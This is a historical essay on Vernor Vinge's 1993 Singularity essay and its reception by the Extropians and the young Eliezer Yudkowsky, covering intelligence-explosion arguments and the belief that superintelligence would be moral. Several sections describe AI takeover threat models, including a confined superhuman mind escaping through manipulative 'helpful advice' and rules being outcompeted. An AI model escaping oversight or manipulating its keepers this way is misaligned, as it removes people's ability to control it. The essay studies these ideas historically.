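# How the early singularitarians adopted Vinge's Singularity without his fears

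## Vinge's 1993 essay and its warnings

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the name "technological Singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he argued that this event was probably less than thirty years away, that nobody could prevent it, and that the human race might not survive it. From 1996, some people who had taken up his idea, most of them in touch through an email list, wanted to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible. They came to call themselves singularitarians. Several of them, especially the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected that a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the best human minds in every intellectual activity) would do what is right without being designed to. Between 2000 and 2004, Yudkowsky gave up that expectation and turned to the question of how to design a benevolent AI.

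Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000, according to SCIFI.radio's obituary. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) dates his first story to 1965, and SFWA's *In Memoriam* lists five Hugo Awards, science fiction's main prize. Before the 1993 essay, he had written about the Singularity in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 and in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Stewart Brand introduced the magazine printing of the essay, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read the novel, and that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

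The Extropians were a circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell, later a law professor, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. Its members discussed life extension, freezing the dead for later revival, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and market societies with little or no state. More's statement of Extropian principles included optimism. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both wrote on the list. The Extropians already wanted much of what Vinge would describe as the best case, including immortality.

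Yudkowsky, born in 1979, grew up in Chicago and attended neither high school nor college. As a teenager in 1996, he wrote an essay welcoming the Singularity. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build the machine that would bring it about. He is now best known for warning that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

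Those two positions differ on whether enough intelligence brings benevolence with it. If any sufficiently clever mind works out what is right and is moved by it, its builder only has to make it clever. The main moral concern is then delay, because people die every day whom such a mind might have saved. But if a mind can grow cleverer without limit and keep whatever goals it started with, the outcome depends on those first goals, and a builder who hurries past them may do irreparable harm. Vinge's essay contains material for both answers, so its argument deserves a close reading before we turn to its reception.

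### Four routes and a runaway

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) begins with four ways technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge treats the variety of routes as a reason for confidence that such intelligence will arrive. He adds that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they will build a better one shortly afterwards.

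Vinge expected the event within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. His friend Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with annotations from 2003, when he still found the range reasonable.

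Vinge knew that his forecast could be wrong. In August 1992 the company Thinking Machines had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and its participants disagreed widely about how much computing a brain does. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be ten orders of magnitude. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up. By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was that people might have all the hardware they need and still not know how to organise the software. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum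 effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what the software can do, and runaway improvement would never start.

Vinge argued that technological progress, which had so far moved at the speed of human thought, would go faster once something more intelligent drove it. Such an intelligence could make an even more intelligent successor in less time than it took to make the first, so progress would keep accelerating. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variant has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran those trials much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from the animals. Vinge expected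 the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible for it, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. He cited a Greg Bear story in which the major changes happen within hours.

The runaway creates the limit on prediction that gives the Singularity its name. Our models of the future rest on experience of a world in which humans are the most intelligent beings, and they fail when that stops being true. Vinge reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who extrapolate carefully, had met this limit first. They felt "an opaque wall across the future" where they had once placed galactic empires. Stan Ulam recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress growing very fast. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. When asked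 what would happen a month or a day afterwards, he said he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind.

A reader who accepts this limit has no good reason to be sure that the new minds will be hostile or that they will be kind.

### Good's docile machine

Vinge credited the idea of a runaway in machine intelligence to I. J. Good, a British statistician. In the 1960s, Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better ones and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

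Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but did "not pursue its most disturbing consequences." Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good's happy ending depends entirely on the machine being docile, and Vinge saw no reason to expect that of something so far above its makers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Someone who believed that would want to build one quickly. Vinge was kinder to Good in his 2003 notes, where he wrote that on a second reading the paper was even more insightful than the passage he had quoted, and that Good had foreseen partnerships between humans and machines as an intermediate step.

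### Why nobody could stop it or lock it up

Vinge thought it hopeless to try to prevent the Singularity, however dangerous it might be. Even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he wrote, progress toward it would continue. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors, so a law or custom against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. This applies to each step along the way, so there is no single machine that everyone could agree not to build. But Vinge asserted that bans would fail more than he showed it. He did not discuss treaties, inspection or any technology that states had held back, and his one example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

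People might instead build a superhuman intelligence and keep it cut off from the world. Vinge disagreed about this with K. Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and co-founded the Foresight Institute the same year. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and threatened the human status quo, but held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years, in what were only minutes to them, to compose helpful advice that would incidentally set it free.

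Vinge called a mind that was human in kind but much faster "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would require a different kind of mind, just as a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life would produce no human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. His argument against confinement is stronger because it assumes only a weakly superhuman mind.

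That left rules inside the mind itself, like the Laws of Robotics that govern the machines in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. As in his argument about prevention, the careful builder loses to the careless one. The objection is weaker where there is less competition, since a builder with a long lead or no rivals could accept the less able machine. Vinge did not take up that case. He briefly expressed regret over the Asimov dream, in which a willing slave with a thousand times our abilities grants every safe wish and still has nearly all its time free. That universe would be full of "benevolent gods", he wrote, and one of his wishes might be to join them.

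### Extinction, and what might be worse

Vinge wrote that the result of the Singularity could be "pretty bad", and that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility. He mentioned extinction almost in passing, along with Drexler's remark that governments with mature nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Vinge wrote more about outcomes in which something like us survives. He suggested thinking of the different ways humans treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have uses for roughly human-level intelligence, in embedded devices or in the lower workings of larger minds. Some of these lesser minds might only process signals. Others might be quite humanlike, except for a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. None of them would need to be flesh and blood, and they might be the closest thing to human beings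 left. Vinge thought this might be more frightening than extinction. It could happen without malice, if the superior minds simply found the inferior ones useful.

Vinge offered one consoling idea, which he remembered as Good's although he could not find the source. The idea, the "Meta-Golden Rule," is that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. Vinge called it wonderful and paradoxical, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it and that its benefit to those who follow it was hard to state. He added that if humans could live by it, that might be some evidence that such kindness is possible in this universe, but he did not say that a superintelligence would adopt the rule.

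In his 2003 annotations, Vinge added the danger of a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours. Planning could help with a "soft takeoff", which would take decades or more than a century, but a hard one would be very difficult to plan for. For Vinge, its most nightmarish form would be an arms race between two states, in which "some very destructive goals" replace all human judgment in the last few hours.

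### Grounds for hope

The essay's subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and Vinge meant it as a real question. He argued that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but added that "we are the initiators." Just as small things can set off even the largest avalanche, he wrote, humans are free to set the initial conditions and so make events less hostile to themselves than they might have been. He conceded that it may be hard to tell which nudge is the right one.

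Vinge favored what he called intelligence amplification, which meant strengthening human minds through computers and networks. He thought it would be much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He spent much of the essay proposing projects for it, including chess tournaments for teams of people and machines, software that both guides its user and takes guidance, the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and research on connecting nerves to silicon. Through amplification, people would grow into the new era and at least take part in it.

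Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be clearly safer than building AI, but he reported that it was not. One reader of his draft had pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite." Humans, he wrote, carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them see competition as deadly. In the essay's most hopeful sentence about AI itself, he then suggested that a creature built from scratch might possibly be much more benign than one whose core descends from "fang and talon."

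It is easy to read too much into the sentence. Vinge hedged it twice, with "might" and "possibly", and his reason was that a new creature would lack the aggression that evolution bred into us. A machine without that aggression could still be indifferent to people and treat them as humans treat animals in the way of a building site. Vinge did not suggest that the creature would reason its way to goodness. That belief, which relied on the machine's intelligence rather than its origins, spread among his readers after 1996.

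Vinge ends the essay by imagining that everything goes well. Humans become their own successors, those who choose to stay as they are get treated kindly, and everyone who wants to can live about as long as the universe allows. He still found the prospect intimidating. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it used to be. Superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and pieces of a self might be copied and merged. He thought this future resembled our happiest dreams in some ways and his worst case in others.

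Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of "good and evil", since that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. He still expected some notions of ethics to apply, and he thought that research on amplification and fast communication would clarify them. Our moral categories could just as easily fail to fit a future we would hate, so his claim doesn't imply that superior minds will find better ones and live by them.

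### A machine without an account of its goals

In the abstract, which is blunter than the rest of the essay, Vinge wrote that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended." People could outlive that era, though, and he went on to ask whether events can be guided so that we survive. He never answered with a probability. He was confident that the Singularity would come if it was possible at all, and that neither confinement nor rules would contain a superhuman intelligence. But he remained unsure to the last page what the Singularity would do to us. He wrote that, despite his optimism about technology, he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

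One reason for the uncertainty is that the essay doesn't explain how a machine comes to want anything. Vinge borrows each picture of its motives from some familiar creature. The prisoner wants to get out because a human prisoner would, the superior mind uses the inferior one because humans use animals, and the willing slave is willing because Asimov wrote him so. These comparisons all leave out the fact that people build an AI. Its programmers will have some influence over what it wants, as rabbits never had over what humans want. Vinge spoke of "initial conditions" but did not ask whether the machine's goals might be among them or how one would set them, and his rules only restrain a mind that already has its own purposes.

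Readers could fill this gap in different ways. An optimist could suppose that high intelligence brings good goals, and nothing in the essay directly refutes this. The rabbit analogy suggests that the machine wouldn't obey us, but it could disobey us and still wish us well. A pessimist could equally suppose that its goals would be arbitrary and that it would be powerful enough to harm us in pursuing them. Vinge had given strong reasons to think that humans would lose control, but much weaker ones to think that this would be a disaster. Readers could therefore accept his Singularity and drop his fears without contradicting him, as long as they had an independent reason to trust the machine.

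### The symposium text and the magazine text

Vinge's essay has two main versions, both from 1993. He wrote the first for the VISION-21 Symposium, held on 30 and 31 March and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He then revised it as *Technological Singularity* (1993) for the winter issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with a much wider readership. The two versions differ in several important places. Quotations here are from the symposium text, which is fuller.

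| Passage | Symposium text | *Whole Earth Review* text |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, with the end of the "human era" | Present | Absent |
| Drexler on superhuman machines | They are coming soon and threaten the human status quo | They are coming soon |
| How the confined mind gets out | By "helpful advice" | By "a way to escape" |
| Rules built into the mind | Strict enough "to be safe" | Strict enough "to be effective" |
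| Asimov's dream of the willing slave | Present | Absent |
| Good's Meta-Golden Rule | Present | Absent |
| Extinction as one possibility | Present | Present |
| A mind built from scratch may be more benign | Present | Present |

The magazine version is a little calmer. It lacks the starkest sentence and Drexler's agreement about the threat, but also two of the gentler passages. Vinge restored the Meta-Golden Rule in his 2003 notes. An online copy, Vinge's *The Singularity* (1993), keeps the abstract but uses some of the revised wording, so quotations of the same sentence do not always agree. These differences matter less to the history of the idea than what the versions share. All of them include the arguments about competition, confinement and rules, and all mention extinction, so anyone who read the whole essay in the 1990s had met the warnings.

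### Evidence from the time and from memory

Two kinds of evidence show how the Extropians and Yudkowsky responded to those warnings. The first is the posts to the list, essays and plans for building an AI that survive from the years in question. They show what people argued at the time, though someone writing to win an argument may not have said everything they believed. The second is a series of blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote about his own views in 2008. These are the best source for why he changed his mind, but he wrote them after the change and as a lesson in error, which gave him a reason to exaggerate how he used to think. He warns that his memory is unreliable on dates, so where a recollection and a dated document disagree about when he held a view, the document deserves more trust.

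## The 1996 essay and the Extropian debate over Vinge

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in 1996 and decided almost at once to spend his life on it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a retrospective blog post, he writes that at eleven he had expected to work on nanotechnology. Once he learned of the Singularity, it seemed obvious to him that minds smarter than human would change the future more than any advance in materials, and that nanotechnology would be just one of the tools they produced. The idea suited him because he already saw intelligence as the most unfairly distributed human advantage and wanted everyone, including himself, to have more of it.

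Yudkowsky got the idea from Vinge, but apparently not from the 1993 essay. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, the programmer Hal Finney (1996) told the list that Vinge had invented the term in *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky replied that he had first met it in Vinge's postscript to a story he called "Run, Bookworm, Run!" (actually "Bookworm, Run!"), which is about a chimpanzee with an artificially amplified mind. Another list member, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), quoted the reply in a post of the same title and thought it was correct. Yudkowsky may therefore have chosen his vocation before he read anything by Vinge on confinement or extinction. By September 1998 he was debating Vinge's concept on the list with Vinge himself, so he cannot have missed the essay for long.

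Others were already writing about the Singularity. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) had set out a definition and several routes to it in April. Yudkowsky stood out for his eagerness to recruit. On 28 November he posted an open letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, and complained in it that the Extropians had discussed contacting this person and then done nothing. Two days later, in a post about a form letter, he asked for help presenting the idea to outsiders. He wanted to keep the word "Extropian" out of the letter where possible, because they were promoting the Singularity and not "the cult phenomenon".

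### The essay and its versions

Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November 1996, together with a second web page about enhancing human intelligence. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he said the essay was meant to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human." It would also explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile and offer an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

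He went on revising the essay for years. Most readers know the version dated 27 May 2001, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), but its wording is poor evidence for what he wrote at seventeen. Posts from the time are better evidence. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, posted on 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky quoted the essay's definition of smartness and its account of what he called a "Perceptual Transcend". The earliest firm date for the speed-up argument is 18 September 1998, when Hanson quoted a long passage of it on the list. Yudkowsky may have written that part in 1996 as well, but the 1996 quotations do not include it.

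### Doubling speeds

In the 1998 wording, Yudkowsky starts by observing that computer performance doubles every couple of years, although the researchers responsible think no faster than before. On that trend, he expected computers to match the human brain around 2035, after which some of the researchers would be computers. These machines would spend two years doubling the speed of computers, themselves included. The next doubling would again take them two years of thinking, but only one calendar year. The one after that would take six months. "Six months later," he wrote, "the computing power goes to infinity."

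The later version opens with a shorter form of the argument, which Papworth (2005) quoted on her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. By then Yudkowsky had moved the date for human-equivalent hardware forward to 2021, and he added that he would like to do it sooner.

The arithmetic is right. After *n* doublings the machines think 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, so two subjective years take 2/2ⁿ calendar years. The doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, so *n* of them take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which never exceeds four.

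| Doublings completed | Calendar time for the latest | Total calendar time | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 5 | 6 weeks | 3.875 years | 32 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 3.996 years | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 1,048,576 |

At the old fixed pace, ten doublings would take twenty years, and the speed would stay finite forever. It becomes infinite when the speed feeds back into the research. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity becomes infinite a singularity, but Vinge had used the word for the point where our models fail.

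The calculation assumes that thinking time is the only limit on progress. But somebody also has to build each new generation of machines, and factories and experiments don't speed up just because the designers think faster. If this adds a fixed six months to every doubling, ten doublings take nine years instead of four. After that, the speed doubles about once every six months, which is still extraordinarily fast, but it never becomes infinite.

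The calculation also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each one is twice as hard as the one before, machines that think twice as fast will still take two years per doubling. Whether Yudkowsky's explosion happens therefore depends on how quickly the work gets harder. The trend in computer speeds cannot settle that, because it does not show what happens when the researchers speed up too.

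### Smartness and the Perceptual Transcend

Yudkowsky called the speed-up a pessimistic projection because it left out any improvement in the quality of thought. Vinge had made a similar distinction between a mind that is merely faster and one of a different kind, but had not explained the difference, as Yudkowsky tried to do. One of the essay's epigraphs, which Yudkowsky copied into a list post in December 1996, concerns Charlie, the hero of *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence a surgeon raises. Charlie has the abilities we expect of a computer, learning dozens of languages and forgetting nothing, but he misses the important point that if a simple operation could improve the brain without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made the same change long ago.

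In the wording he quoted on 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. He traced these to "semantic primitives", the concepts that a mind handles as single pieces. A fluent reader, for example, takes in a word whole, while a child assembles it from letters. How a mind manipulates its primitives determines what is obvious to it. The ways they can fit together determine what it can comprehend, and its ability to manipulate the resulting structures determines what it can invent. He compared the gap between comprehending and inventing to the gap in computer science between NP, the problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P, the problems it can solve quickly.

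A Perceptual Transcend happens when the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Whatever people could once comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever they could once invent becomes simply obvious. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind one such step beyond ours would perceive all human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as we perceive a picture. He thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, since the builders would only need to automate existing structures. He admitted not knowing whether such a mind would go on to form new kinds of thought, and said he had invented the concept of a Perceptual Transcend in about thirty seconds.

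Twirlip of Greymist (1996), evidently the list member Damien Sullivan, was not persuaded. *Re: Singularity-worship* asked how Yudkowsky could be sure that his model extended beyond the human case, and drew a comparison from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter describes a programming language, BLoop, in which a program can repeat a step only a number of times fixed in advance. A second language, FLoop, removes that limit and can compute anything that any computer can. A third, GLoop, would be stronger still, but nobody can construct it. FLoop is more powerful than BLoop, but it would be a mistake to infer an endless series of such improvements. Humans, who can follow any program step by step with pencil and paper, might already be at FLoop's level.

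Yudkowsky answered partly by claiming authority. He considered his own mind abnormal, strong in some abilities at a cost in others, and said that this had taught him the "sheer blank impossibility" of imagining someone smarter than oneself, which readers could not check. He gave a better answer on 3 December, when he wrote that people would need billions of years of labour to follow a Power's thoughts step by step, so their ability to do so in principle hardly mattered. He made this more exact in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), using the example of a program that needs a machine with at least 10¹⁸ distinct states. A brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses could work through the program piece by piece, but could never hold a picture of what the whole thing was doing.

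That is a good reply to the claim that humans can understand everything. It gives weaker support to the essay's larger conclusion, that discussing life after the Singularity is futile, because a mind we cannot follow in detail might still behave in ways we can predict. Yudkowsky partly conceded this in 1998, when he said he might even bet that the behaviour humans could observe would obey a few simple rules.

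### The case for haste

Yudkowsky's moral argument was that he could not work out the meaning of life but a superintelligence might, so the sensible thing to do in the meantime was to create one. In the post of 3 December 1996, he stated the provisional goal as "Find the Meaning via Singularity". He had written in the announcement two weeks earlier that people should get there as fast as possible.

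The second version, unlike the first, needs a premise that justifies haste: either every route to the Singularity leads to much the same outcome, or the harm from waiting outweighs the differences. If the route affects what the resulting minds care about, someone who wants those minds to discover the meaning of life and act on it has a reason to go carefully, and perhaps slowly. Yudkowsky believed that every route led to much the same outcome, because he expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to reason its way to the right goals. Vinge had also thought the Singularity inevitable, but he had hoped that people could choose the initial conditions well, whereas Yudkowsky's version left them little to choose except when it would happen.

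### What Yudkowsky took from Vinge and what he left

Yudkowsky took the name "Singularity" from Vinge, along with the idea that superhuman intelligence is what matters about it. He also adopted Vinge's ideas of runaway progress and a limit on how far people can predict the future.

Yudkowsky borrowed some of his vocabulary from Vinge's fiction. The "Powers" of the 1996 posts are the superhuman minds of Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), and *Singularity Analysis* discusses the word in connection with that book. The novel divides the galaxy into zones, and Powers can exist only in the outermost, the Transcend. Yudkowsky's "Perceptual Transcend" very probably comes from there too. The plot centres on a Power called the Blight, which destroys another Power and enslaves or kills whole civilisations, so anyone who took the word from the novel knew of at least one Power that was neither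 ethical nor harmless.

None of the passages that we can date to 1996 mentions Vinge's argument against confinement or his fear of extinction. They are too few to prove that the complete essay left these out, but the announcement, in which Yudkowsky chose what to emphasise, contains no hint of danger either. He did address both subjects in his post of 3 December, where he assured Twirlip that the Powers would be ethical and that "they won't knock us off." He also warned against building anything like Asimov's Laws of Robotics into a machine, because he thought the attempt could backfire badly and make the machine less safe. Vinge had rejected such laws because they would make a machine less able than its competitors.

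Yudkowsky was also inconsistent about Vinge's limit on prediction. He told his readers that beings smarter than humans were utterly incomprehensible, and he held other people's pictures of the future to that limit. But he then told the Extropian mailing list what those beings would value, relying on an argument about how minds choose their goals.

### The 1998 discussion

By 1998 Robin Hanson had grown impatient with conversations about the Singularity, which ranged so widely that nobody examined any one claim for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge responded. The discussion then continued, open to anyone, on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. The record includes fifteen selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

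On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and the progress that followed it would be qualitatively harder to understand than any in the past. Beyond these claims, the nature of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted". He then gave his odds, joking that it was foolish to bet. He thought a very hard takeoff, arising from huge numbers of small connected devices, was most likely. The second most likely outcome was no Singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into a kind of superorganism. He did not say whether any of these would be good for humanity, and his summary left out his warnings of 1993.

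Hanson gave up, replying "O.K. Uncle" and complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow when superhumans arrived. He said Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but would not defend them.

#### How fast?

Most of the selected posts with detailed arguments are about speed. Hanson observed that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter, and that this would change within decades if their total power grew to a thousand or a million times humanity's. Hanson was willing to suppose so, but answered that even then, continued growth at the present rate would give a doubling about every two years, which might not be enough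 for Vinge's scenario.

Hanson called the passage from "Staring into the Singularity" the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that hardware's doubling time shrinks as more computing goes into research. He objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in the doubling time, and he didn't think that hiring twice as many chip researchers next year would halve it. This is evidence against the assumption that thinking is the only limit. It is weaker evidence against the prospect of faster minds, because a thousand extra researchers get in each other's way, a problem that one researcher with a thousand times as long to think doesn't have.

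Yudkowsky replied the same day that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings to infinity. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself, any of which he thought would disrupt the trend sooner. He was confident instead "because I, personally, think I can do it." Given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of something like a Manhattan Project, he believed he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

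Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback loop was running and had produced steady exponential growth. He saw no reason for the next stage to be explosive. Max More had raised a related doubt in his comment for Hanson. More fully expected human-level AI, but not a quick jump from there to something far beyond it.

Yudkowsky thought this the best objection anyone had made, and he answered it at length in *Singularity Analysis*. He argued that a machine with human abilities would also keep a computer's advantages. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to IBM's chess program Deep Blue, so that whenever Kasparov wondered about a move, he could check a million positions in a fraction of a second. An AI with a comparable talent for programming could rewrite itself. Each gain in intelligence would let it make its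 code more efficient, which would make it more intelligent again.

The outcome depends on the size of each gain compared with the one before. If every gain leads to another half as large, the total is only twice the first gain, and the machine gets stuck. If each is nine tenths as large, the total is ten times the first. The process runs away only when each gain is at least as large as the last, a threshold Yudkowsky named the "Transcend Point". He expected a self-improving AI to cross it before reaching human level, but he had no measurements, and he twice wrote that More could be right. He noted that people are all roughly equally intelligent, and that this level might mark a general bottleneck. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later made the relative size of successive gains the central issue, under the name of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

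#### Could anyone understand it?

Finney questioned the popular comparison that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. He wrote that insects do not understand people but do have a working model of the world that people fit into. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and fleas and cockroaches thrive in human houses. He suggested that we might similarly predict a few things about superior minds without understanding their thoughts, but he did not discuss what happens to insects when people decide to get rid of them.

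Sullivan argued that the Singularity had in a sense already happened, because language, money and law let people combine into something with more than human abilities. Companies build Boeing 747s, for example, though no single person fully understands one. Michael Lorrey thought the Singularity was a horizon that would recede forever, since people would grow more intelligent as they approached it. He told those who fell behind not to feel bad, because there would always be niches, reservations and uses for them. Vinge had imagined much the same arrangement in 1993 and thought it might be more frightening than extinction.

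Vinge's reply to Lorrey on 19 September comes closer to his old unease than anything else he wrote in the selected posts. To him, the word "horizon" suggested that the same people would still be there to enjoy the view, and he doubted it. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, a change so great that we would hardly call the child an embryo with improvements. In computer systems that split and recombine their parts, he thought, the notion of a lasting self might not survive at all. He found it hard to see this as "us" simply moving on to better things.

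#### Where the danger went

None of the fifteen posts is mainly about whether a superintelligence would harm people or how anyone might control it, and the danger comes up only in passing. Finney worried about social strain between people who rush ahead and people who hold back. Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. He said superintelligences would not raise humans to their own level, but whether they would leave us alone "remains uncertain". The selection may understate how much the list discussed the danger, because Hanson had steered the discussion toward growth and timing, and many other posts went to the list.

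In his comment for Hanson, Nick Bostrom argued that people would be able to influence the values of the minds they created, and that intelligence alone would not make such a mind rebel in favour of some worthier purpose. He could imagine a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, although he did not see why anybody would build one. The other participants could have asked how someone might build one by accident, but in the selected posts they argued about doubling times instead.

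Yudkowsky did consider extinction that year, in *Singularity Analysis*. He wrote that human survival depended on whether superintelligences would still need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead." He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers and did not need one.

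## The argument that a superintelligence would be moral, 1996 to 1999

Yudkowsky could treat human survival as an open question in 1998 because he trusted a superintelligence to settle it correctly. He gave his reasons on the Extropians list in November and December 1996 and added new ones in 1998 and 1999.

On 22 November 1996, Yudkowsky used "morality" to mean the instincts that evolution left in us, among them racism and self-righteousness, and "ethics" to mean what a mind would work out for itself. He expected the Powers to discard the instincts, including the wish to survive, and to build their motives on the Meaning of Life once they had deduced it. They would share one ethical system, and the right side of any dispute would be so obvious that no dispute would take place. If human life had a true meaning, they would know it instantly, and they would upload and upgrade us. So although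 he believed that a superintelligence would be moral without being designed to be, he did not expect it to show human decency on a larger scale.

### Intelligence and goodness

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls an intuitive version of the belief that a superintelligence would be moral. Somebody asked him how he knew this, arguing that being a good person takes wisdom and has nothing to do with intelligence. He had heard similar claims as a child, when he questioned his parents' religion and they told him that logic has limits and that he would understand when he had more experience. He concluded that people who belittle intelligence do not understand it. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking. He also observed that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who betray each other for their own advantage both end up worse off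 than if they had cooperated. So it seemed to him that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

The chimpanzee example shows that ethics requires some intelligence, but so does fraud. Intelligence may help a person serve good aims without being the source of those aims. Yudkowsky was also generalising from a single case, himself, a human teenager who already wanted to be good. In those years he was writing that the strong exist to serve the weak.

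Posts from the time match Yudkowsky's memory of how he received the objection. On 8 December 1996 a list member remarked that human experience shows superintelligence need not come with more sophisticated values. Yudkowsky declined to go into detail, but replied that nobody should be able to read that sentence without sensing a possible flaw.

### From a tissue to the Meaning of Life

By then Yudkowsky had set out an argument. On 3 December Sullivan had asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer, and whose life the phrase referred to. He wrote that, for him, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky answered later that day with a theory of how minds handle goals.

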